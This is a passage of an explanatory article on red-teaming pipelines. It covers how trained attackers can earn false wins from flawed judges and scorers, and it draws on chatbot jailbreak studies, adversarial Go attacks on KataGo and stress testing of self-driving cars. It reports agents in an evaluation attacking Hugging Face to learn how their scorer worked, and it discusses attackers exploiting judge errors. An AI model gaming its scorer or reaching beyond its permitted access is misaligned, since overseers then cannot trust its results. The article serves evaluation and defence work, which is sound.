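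Even Jev's false-presence rate could produce many false wins if an attacker usually omitted the required item. Suppose 900 of 1,000 attacks omit it and the detector finds nothing in them. At a rate of 2.5%, the checker would accept about 22 of these attacks. If the detector missed the item in 5 of the other 100 attacks, false wins would outnumber genuine ones by more than four to one. The rates in the table therefore don't show what share of an attacker's wins would be false.

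### Did the answer break the intended policy?

A judge can also credit the attacker with breaking one policy when the chatbot has done something else wrong. Liu and colleagues call this off-target credit. In their invented example, the attacker's goal is to obtain a chocolate-cake recipe. The chatbot gives out someone's email address and phone number, which may be serious, but no recipe, and the judge still records a break.

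The bank's scorer already had a safeguard against this. It judged each answer against the selected goal and vetoed any break it attributed to an unrelated failure. But the veto relied on the judge, which could also be wrong about whether a failure was unrelated.

To look for such errors, the researchers searched logged verdicts from Opus 4.8 and found 274 credited breaks where the explanation suggested that the chatbot's behaviour might not match the goal. One author read the goal, the success criterion and the chatbot's answer in each case, and found that the attacker had not achieved the goal in any of them. Jev rejected 223 of the 274 false breaks (81.4%) and accepted the other 51.

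A judge could do well on this test by rejecting almost everything. In a broader comparison, Jev rejected about a third of the breaks that Opus had credited, so it was much more likely to reject the known false wins than Opus's breaks in general. But the labels in that comparison came from Opus, so they cannot show how often Jev was correcting Opus and how often it was missing a real win.

The researchers also trained a small model called Laya on Opus's verdicts, which raised its agreement with Opus from 52.7% to 92.3%. Jev agreed with Opus 80.3% of the time. Laya's higher agreement does not show that it is the better judge, because a perfect copy of Opus would repeat all 274 of Opus's mistakes, and the researchers do not report how Laya handled those cases. The two models also seem to have been tested on different samples. Their precision, recall and agreement rates imply that Opus had credited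 a break in about 57% of Jev's cases but only about 21% of Laya's.

The 274 cases are good evidence that a strong judge model can award false wins, but not of how often it does. The researchers chose cases with suspicious explanations, so the sample gives no error rate for attacks in general and could exclude errors with convincing explanations. Only one person reviewed the cases, so there is no measure of how often a second reviewer would have agreed. The verdicts also come from one financial-services setting. The researchers compared the judges on recorded answers and did not train an attacker with Jev in place of Opus, so it is unknown whether a different judge would have changed what the attacker learned.

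Liu and colleagues warn that a judge's error is not necessarily evidence that the attacker learned to exploit it, because any imperfect judge will sometimes credit an attacker by accident. They also point out that the goal generator may repeat goals that have earned off-target reward. False wins could then become more common because the system keeps returning to goals that the judge scores inaccurately, even if the attacker has become no better at misleading the judge. The researchers have not tested ways to prevent this.

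### How other researchers protect the reward

One approach is to reward the attacker for keeping the original intent of its task. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a system that trains a single model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request and earns extra reward if a classifier gives the new version the same label as the original. The check is coarse because the attacker could switch to a different harmful request and still get the same label.

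Self-RedTeam also has a proof of safety that depends on its judge. The contest is zero-sum, and the proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. At an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. If training reaches one, no prompt can push the defender's score below zero, because the defender could have refused instead. But a reward model assigns the score, so if it rates a harmful answer as safe, the defender can give that answer and still satisfy the theorem.

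Guo and colleagues use a filter instead of a reward, dropping a conversation from training once a classifier finds that the attacker's question has drifted from the goal. In a smaller version of their experiment, removing this filter lowered the attacker's success rate by 3.5 to 10 percentage points, depending on the opponent. But the filter checks only the attacker's questions, so the judge could still misread an off-target answer to a relevant question.

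Written rubrics can make the judge's task more precise. Bullwinkel and colleagues have OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score each answer on several criteria, then multiply the scores. An answer that is harmful but irrelevant to the objective therefore gets almost nothing, whereas an average would give it partial credit. GPT-4.1 also scores the attacker's prompts for faithfulness to the objective, and a few automatic checks override the judge when a prompt's format suggests that it is not an attack. When the researchers train only the attacker, GPT-4.1 is both the opponent and the judge.

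In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) had a large language model write a separate rubric for each goal. They too tried using the opponent as the judge, which generally produced better attackers than a fixed small judge did. They report more reward hacking in early experiments that rewarded an attacker directly with one automatic detector, but no significant examples with the varied goals and rubrics. This is encouraging, but they did not have humans check whether the attacks succeeded, so some of the judge's errors could have gone unnoticed.

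Several teams also score the finished attacker with a different judge from the one used in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues switch from GPT-4.1 to a classifier released with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Guo and colleagues train with a small classifier, HarmAug-Guard, and test with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They had found that HarmAug-Guard wrongly flagged 27% and 7.2% of the harmless prompts in two datasets. Those figures don't directly give its error rate on chatbots' answers, but they show why a second judge was useful.

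### Do false wins become more common with training?

If an attacker learned only to exploit errors peculiar to its training judge, training should not much improve its success rate under a different judge. Results from two of the teams allow us to compare that success rate before and after training.

| Attacker | Scorer at test time | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
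|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4o | 37.0% | 81.5% |
| Padmakumar and colleagues, training goals | A larger judge model with the same kind of rubrics | 33.9% | 85% |
| Padmakumar and colleagues, new goals | Programmed detectors | 20.9% | 29.4% |

Guo and colleagues' result is the strongest evidence that training taught an attacker more than its judge's quirks. The attacker's success rate more than doubled when judged by GPT-4o, which had played no part in its reward. GPT-4o could still share some of HarmAug-Guard's mistakes, so three of the researchers rated 132 exchanges from 30 conversations themselves. Their agreement with GPT-4o was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.747, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But that figure covers all the ratings together, and the researchers do not say how many of GPT-4o's credited wins the human reviewers would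 have rejected.

The results from Padmakumar and colleagues are harder to interpret. The attacker improved far less on new goals, but the scorer changed along with the goals, so either could explain the difference. Attackers never won on some new goals because the software that prepared their instructions had changed the goal so much that the detector was checking for something else. That mismatch would hide real wins rather than create false ones.

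*A Coin Flip for Safety* has much more human labelling. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four openly available models, and people labelled 6,642 of the answers that an automatic judge had scored as harmful. By the paper's counts, people rated 5,205 of these as harmless, which would make 78% of the wins credited by the judge false. This share is uncertain because the paper gives 78% as the share of harmful answers, and also describes the harmful and harmless groups as relatively balanced.

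The five attacks use the judge in different ways. One feeds the judge's score back into its search for a better prompt, as reinforcement learning does. Another, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts and keeps the answer the judge rates most likely to be harmful. The researchers report that Best-of-N benefits disproportionately from the judge's false alarms, even though it involves no learning. If a judge wrongly marked 1 in every 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, independently each time, a single attempt would have a 0.1% chance of a false win, but 10,000 attempts would almost certainly produce at least one. A large share of false wins therefore doesn't by itself show that an attacker has learned to mislead its judge.

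A more direct test would have people review credited wins from the same attacker before and after training, without knowing which were which. None of these studies reports such a comparison. In the earlier idealised calculation, training makes false and genuine wins more common by the same factor, so a rise in the number of false wins could come from ordinary reinforcement. A rise in their share of credited wins would suggest that training had favoured them over genuine wins. For now, there is good evidence that judges credit false wins and that some trained attackers also succeed under other judges, but not that attackers win mainly by misleading the judge.

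### Agents that look for the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concludes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not by stealing answers. It found that many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. In their recorded reasoning, agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but METR believes OpenAI never implemented that check. The investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour.

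Those agents sought information about a scorer while carrying out a task. An attacker trained on a judge's mistakes does not have to, because the reward alone can make prompts that the judge wrongly counts as successful more common. Both could happen in one system, since training might reward an agent for investigating its scorer, but they require different evidence. An agent's actions and recorded reasoning can reveal that it looked for a scorer. To find out whether a judge's mistakes have shaped an attacker, researchers need to compare its wins at different stages of training. Better isolation of the scorer could stop an agent from inspecting it, but would not stop an attacker from learning from the judge's mistakes.

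## How can a testing pipeline tell a fault in the system from a fault in the scorer?

A testing team can find out what an attacker's wins depend on by changing one part of the experiment at a time and seeing whether the wins continue. It should write down what counts as a win before it looks at any outcomes, because people who have already seen the results may choose a standard that suits them. The team can then:

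1. score the same outcomes again with an independent scorer;
2. give the opponent more search or thinking time;
3. patch the suspected fault and retrain the attacker;
4. try the attack on other opponents;
5. have people rule on a random sample of outcomes.

Wang and colleagues did not work from such a list, but their experiments on the two Go attacks cover much of it.

| | Early-pass attack | Ring-capture attack |
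|---|---|---|
| **Different scorer** | KataGo wins once players remove dead stones | Attacker still wins |
| **More search** | Stops working by 32 visits | Wins 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits |
| **Patch** | Loses all 1,000 games | Wins 0 of 50 games, then 47% of 400 after more training |
| **Other opponents** | Wins about 22% against an older KataGo network | Wins 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo |
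| **Novice human player** | Loses both games | Loses both games |

Only the games against the novice came out the same way for both attacks.

### Score the same outcomes again

Testers can run a second scorer on the records of old games or conversations, without running new ones. They can then inspect the outcomes on which the scorers disagree, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which scorer is right. In the bank's guardrail study, the second judge rejected most of the known false wins, but Liu and colleagues knew those wins were false only because a person had read them.

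Agreement between two scorers is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly counts 10% of failed attacks as successes. If their errors are independent, both will miscount the same failed attack only 1% of the time. If the second scorer repeats half of the first one's errors, both will miscount it 5% of the time. Language models trained on similar text may well share mistakes, so a check that uses different evidence is better. For example, if an attack is supposed to make an AI agent delete a file, software can check whether the file is gone, which is safer than asking another model to read the agent's account of what it did.

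Testers can also give the scorer outcomes whose correct verdict they already know. For a chatbot, they could keep the attacker's prompts but replace every answer with a plain refusal. If the scorer still counts an attack as successful, the prompt must have caused the error. This control would miss errors that depend on the chatbot's real answers, such as misclassifying a long, partly helpful refusal.

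### Give the opponent more search

In Go, if the attacker's wins disappear when KataGo searches more, that suggests a mistake in KataGo's play, because its search applies the scoring rules exactly. The test cannot show that the designers wanted those rules, because more search only makes KataGo better at winning under them. If KataGo and the referee followed different rules, as in the earlier territory-scoring example, KataGo could search more, still evaluate the early pass as safe, and keep losing.

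Wins that persist when the system searches more also don't show whether the fault is in the system or the scorer. The ring attack won 82% of 50 games when KataGo searched 1 million positions per move, and 72% at 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. But a broken scorer that always named the attacker as the winner would produce wins however much KataGo searched. The ring captures are convincing evidence of a fault in KataGo because the stones have visibly left the board.

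A chatbot given more time to think usually doesn't have the judge's criteria to check its answer against. The extra time might make it refuse more reliably, or it might only change the wording of refusals that the judge had been wrongly counting as successful attacks. Either could lower the attacker's credited win rate, so someone still has to read the answers to tell which happened.

### Patch the suspected fault and retrain

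A useful patch changes the suspected behaviour and little else. The ban on early passing meets this condition fairly well. The patched KataGo was nearly as strong as the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it without search and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

If patching the opponent stops the attacker's wins, the wins depended on the behaviour the patch removed, but that behaviour may not have been a fault. Suppose a judge wrongly scores refusals as compliance when they begin by restating the harmful request. Training the chatbot to leave out the restatement would stop the false wins, and the developers might believe they had fixed a safety problem. Testers should also try changing the scorer while leaving the opponent alone. If either change alone stops the wins, as with the early-pass attack, the wins depended on both the opponent's behaviour and the scorer's ruling.

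The attacker then needs more training, because it may have learned to exploit only one version of the fault. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The old attacker lost all 50 games against one of the resulting networks at 32 visits. After about 1,155 more GPU-days of training, it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. A repaired scorer should also be tested against a retrained attacker, which may find new ways to earn false wins.

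### Try the attack on other opponents

False wins can carry over to other opponents as easily as true ones if the scorer stays the same. If two chatbots refuse in similar words, a judge that misreads one will probably misread the other. A failure to carry over is not evidence of a scorer fault either, because a real weakness may belong to a single network. Another explanation for the ring attacker's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs, is that its search was still predicting KataGo's moves.

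Changing the scorer at the same time is more informative. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the ring attack from the game records and used it on the KGS server under standard human conditions. According to the project's page *Human games*, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games. In the other game he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The KGS wins are strong evidence of a fault in KataGo's play because they did not rely on the original experiment's scoring software.

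### Why a weak player's victory is not enough

Tony Wang, the paper's lead author, was the novice who beat both attackers. He beat the early-pass attacker by 314.5 points in one game and 253.5 in the other. *Human games* does not state the rules, but Wang and colleagues write that they evaluated all games with the modified Tromp-Taylor rules, so he probably won under the same rules that KataGo lost under.

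The games lasted 428 and 473 moves on a board with 361 points. Given the margins and a komi of 6.5, the attacker finished with at most 26 points on the board in one game and 50 in the other. Wang must have kept playing until he had captured nearly everything.

These games confirm that the attacker plays Go badly, but they cannot show whether it exploits a fault in KataGo or in the scorer. An attacker that exploited only the scorer would also lose to someone who captures the stray stones. The ring attacker lost to Wang too, by 65.5 and 36.5 points, although its wins over KataGo do not depend on how anyone treats dead stones.

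The games were also slightly unfair to the attackers, because their search treated Wang as if he were KataGo playing with one visit. The researchers predict that the ring attacker would have lost even with an accurate model of him.

A more informative version of the test would use a human player who did not know about the trick and passed whenever the game seemed to be over. The testers would then score the final board twice, once by the computer count and once after the players had agreed on the dead stones. If the attacker won by the first method and lost by the second, the difference in scoring would be enough to beat a person too, so the trick would not depend on any peculiarity of KataGo's network.

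### Have people rule on a sample

Human review directly compares the scorer's rulings with the intended verdicts. Reviewers should see the whole outcome but not the scorer's ruling, and the sample should include attempts that the scorer rejected. At least two reviewers should rule on each case so that the team can measure how often reviewers disagree.

These rulings also allow the team to correct a success rate for the judge's mistakes. The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of genuine successes that the judge credits, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it rejects. The judge credits some genuine successes and some failures, so

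observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) attributes this estimator to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Suppose a judge counts 60% of attacks as successful and has a sensitivity of 0.95. If its specificity is 0.90, the true success rate is 0.50/0.85, or 58.8%. If its specificity is 0.50, the true success rate is 0.10/0.45, or 22.2%.

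The correction adds uncertainty of its own, because the team has to estimate the judge's error rates from a limited number of human rulings. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for this. When the judge has scored a very large number of attempts, the variance of the corrected rate θ is approximately

[(1 − θ)² · c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² · s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²,

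where s is sensitivity, c is specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of failures and successes that people have labelled. The table uses 100 of each. For comparison, its last row gives the margin of error if the team ignored the judge and simply had people rule on 200 random attempts.

| | Specificity 0.90 | Specificity 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Observed success rate** | 60% | 60% |
| **Corrected success rate** | 58.8% | 22.2% |
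| **Share of credited wins that are false** | 6.9% | 64.8% |
| **95% margin, corrected judge** | ±4.1 points | ±17.1 points |
| **95% margin, people only** | ±6.8 points | ±5.8 points |

The correction makes good use of the human labels with the better judge, but with the worse one the team would learn more by leaving the judge out. Lee and colleagues found both cases among real judges. None of the seven judges they tried would have beaten human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. One of OpenAI's smaller models did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

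### Measure specificity on the trained attacker's outputs

The correction allows successes to be more or less common in the test than in the labelled sample. But it assumes the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both, and training an attacker can break this assumption even if the judge never changes.

Suppose the judge wrongly credits 10 of every 100 failed attacks before training, so its specificity is 0.90. In the idealised calculation from earlier, training multiplies the probability of every credited attempt by the same factor relative to the rejected ones. If that factor is 9, wrongly credited failures become as likely as correctly rejected ones, and the judge's specificity on this attacker's outputs falls to 0.50. If the observed success rate is 60% and sensitivity is still 0.95, a team that used the old specificity would report a true success rate of 58.8%, while the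 correct figure would be 22.2%.

A judge's accuracy also depends on which model produced the answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared judges' verdicts with human labels on sets of answers that were half harmful and half harmless. On answers to direct harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another. The answers came from a pool that an automatic judge had already scored as harmful, so they were probably harder to judge than usual.

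On a balanced set, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. An accuracy of 58% therefore makes the denominator of the correction formula 0.16, so an error of 1 point in the observed rate shifts the corrected rate by more than 6 points. At 45% accuracy, the denominator is negative, and a higher observed rate would imply a lower true one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. It also notes that anyone who reuses a judge's error rates for a different model assumes the judge behaves the same way on both models.

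The labelled sample should therefore come from the final attacker's attempts against the opponent the team is reporting on, and it must include attempts the judge rejected. If people review only the attempts the judge counted as wins, they learn what share of those wins is genuine, but not how many failures the judge correctly rejected or how many genuine wins it missed.

### What 300 clean checks can show

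Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen credited wins and find no false ones. If 1% of the attacker's credited wins were false, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The reviewers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share of false wins is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, so 100 checks with no false wins would put the share below about 3%.

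The bound applies only to the group the team sampled from. If the team had checked 300 random attempts, including losses, it could conclude that fewer than about 1% of attempts were false wins. But if the attacker won only 2% of its attempts, about half of those wins could still be false.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every false win they see. If they catch only 80% of them, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.2%. If they instead catch all of them and find one among the 300, it rises to about 1.6%. If the team then repairs the scorer, it needs a new sample from a retrained attacker, because the old checks were made on an attacker trained on a different reward.

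### Put fault into the reward

These checks find false wins after training. A team can also change the reward so that the attacker earns nothing for outcomes the opponent could not have prevented. Researchers testing self-driving cars encountered such outcomes with adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to find likely ways for a system to fail.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The attacker controlled the pedestrians' movements and the noise in the car's sensors. It received a large penalty if the simulation ended without a collision, and smaller penalties along the way for improbable actions. The reward did not depend on how well the car had driven.

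The attacker found collisions in all three versions of the crossing, but in two of them the pedestrian was to blame. In one, the pedestrian turned towards the car and walked into its path. Only the remaining collision revealed a fault that the designers could fix: the car ignored pedestrians until they had stepped into the road. The simulator had recorded real collisions in every case, so the scorer had not malfunctioned. The researchers had defined a failure as any collision, and they proposed counting only those for which the car was responsible.

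Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, put this idea into practice. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that define a safe distance and the proper response when two road users come closer than that. For each simulated run, they calculated

f = (time steps in which the car responded improperly) / (all time steps).

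A collision counted as a failure only if f was above a chosen threshold. The researchers trained one attacker with the original reward and one with the new reward, then sampled 1,000 sequences of actions from each. Under the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. Under the new reward, the car had behaved improperly at some point before each collision, and in most cases for more than a quarter of the run. In one collision found with the original reward, a pedestrian walks into the side of a passing car. In one found with the new reward, sensor noise leads the car to drive into a pedestrian without stopping.

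In a separate experiment with two cars and two pedestrians, Corso and colleagues tried rewarding variety instead of fault. With the original reward, a pedestrian caused all 25 failures the search returned, typically by approaching a car that had already stopped. With a bonus for failures unlike those already found, the search returned 4 in which a car's own driving brought it too close to a pedestrian and 6 in which one car followed another too closely. Pedestrians caused the other 15, so most of the credited failures were still useless to the car's designers.

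A rule about fault is also part of the scorer, and an attacker can exploit its gaps. Corso and colleagues' simulated car had no built-in delay, so they assumed that road users respond instantly. They warned that such settings affect which failures the search finds.

### Compare the system with a reference driver

In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) decide who is at fault by replaying the collision. They keep the attacking vehicle's path fixed and replace the tested car's speed control with a model of a careful and competent driver, a standard from a United Nations regulation. They count the collision against the tested car only if the model driver avoids it.

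By this test, the tested car was at fault in 88.7% of the collisions generated by CARS, the paper's own system. For three other ways of generating collisions, the figures were 7.3%, 21.1% and 44.8%. The 44.8% figure is based on only about 29 collisions, but the differences are large enough to show that a raw collision count can be a very poor measure of how badly a car drives.

The verdict depends on the reference driver. Under two alternative driver models, the car was at fault in 79.7% and 97.1% of the CARS collisions. The car was at fault under all three models in 73.8%, and in 2.2% none of the modeled drivers could have avoided the crash. The disagreements in this second-scorer test identify the collisions where blame depends on what one expects of a careful driver.

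Xiao and colleagues describe their objective as attribution-aware, but the reward terms they list cover only the attacking vehicle's approach, a collision bonus and a time penalty. They assess fault afterwards, when they replay the collisions. The high share of attributable collisions therefore seems to come from how CARS chooses the attacking vehicle and generates its movements. With a simpler model of those movements, the share was only 45.2%.

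When several vehicles attack, testers also need to know which one caused the crash. *KG-ASG* (2026) notes that existing methods often do not distinguish the vehicle responsible for the final conflict from others that only block the road or add pressure.

### What to do with a confirmed false win

If the scorer exists only for the test, the team should repair it and run the attack again. Rescoring the saved outcomes will show how many of the old wins still count, but not what the attacker would have found with the right reward. The team may need to restart from an early version of the attacker, since one that has specialised in false wins could get too little reward from the repaired scorer to learn much. The false wins are worth keeping as test cases for later scorers.

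If deployment uses the same scorer, the false win may be a real vulnerability, and the team should report it as one. For example, a KataGo bot without search loses to the early-pass attack on a server that counts the board immediately after two passes, regardless of what Go players think of the ruling. The report should attribute the weakness to the combination of the bot and the server's scoring, because changing either could remove it.

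A false win in testing means the judge model flagged a violation where there was none. If a company uses the same judge to screen live answers, someone could exploit this error to get harmless answers blocked or to overload human reviewers with false alarms. The error would not let a harmful answer through, because that would require the judge to miss a real violation.

The published results should list confirmed wins, confirmed false wins, unresolved cases and technical failures separately. Liu and colleagues already separate service errors and unresolved cases from their other results. If people disagree about the standard, the team can report a success rate for each one. For the early-pass attack, the team would report one rate under KataGo's configured rules and another after players had removed the dead stones.

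### What a strict scorer misses

Testers could try to avoid false wins by crediting an attack only if several scorers agree. With two independent judges that each have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, this would cut the share of failed attacks that are credited from 10% to 1%, but raise the share of genuine successes that are not credited from 5% to almost 10%. Less sensitive judges would miss many more genuine successes. If each judge detected 65% of them, both would agree on only 42%.

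Rules about fault can also miss real failures. Xiao and colleagues' reference drivers can brake but not steer, so a collision that a driver could have avoided only by steering does not count against the car. Under Corso and colleagues' rule, a high threshold would excuse a car that drove properly for most of the run and made one fatal mistake at the end. An attacker in training gets no reward for finding such failures, so it learns to try something else.

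A scorer that misses most faults can also make a system look safe. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge for AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the known fault patterns. If it also caught a fifth of individual faulty cases and never raised a false alarm, an observed fault rate of 4% would mean a true rate of 20%. The paper treats such multiples as rough illustrations, because the share of patterns caught can differ from the share of cases caught. It concludes more firmly that a 0% fault rate from such a judge sets no limit on the true rate unless people have independently checked some of the cases.

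Human reviewers should check rejected attempts as well as credited wins, though a small sample may not be enough. If the scorer rejects 10,000 attempts and reviewers find no genuine faults in 300 of them, there could still be about 100 among the rest. Reviewers can use a lenient scorer to prioritize which rejected attempts to read, while still using the strict one to credit the attacker.
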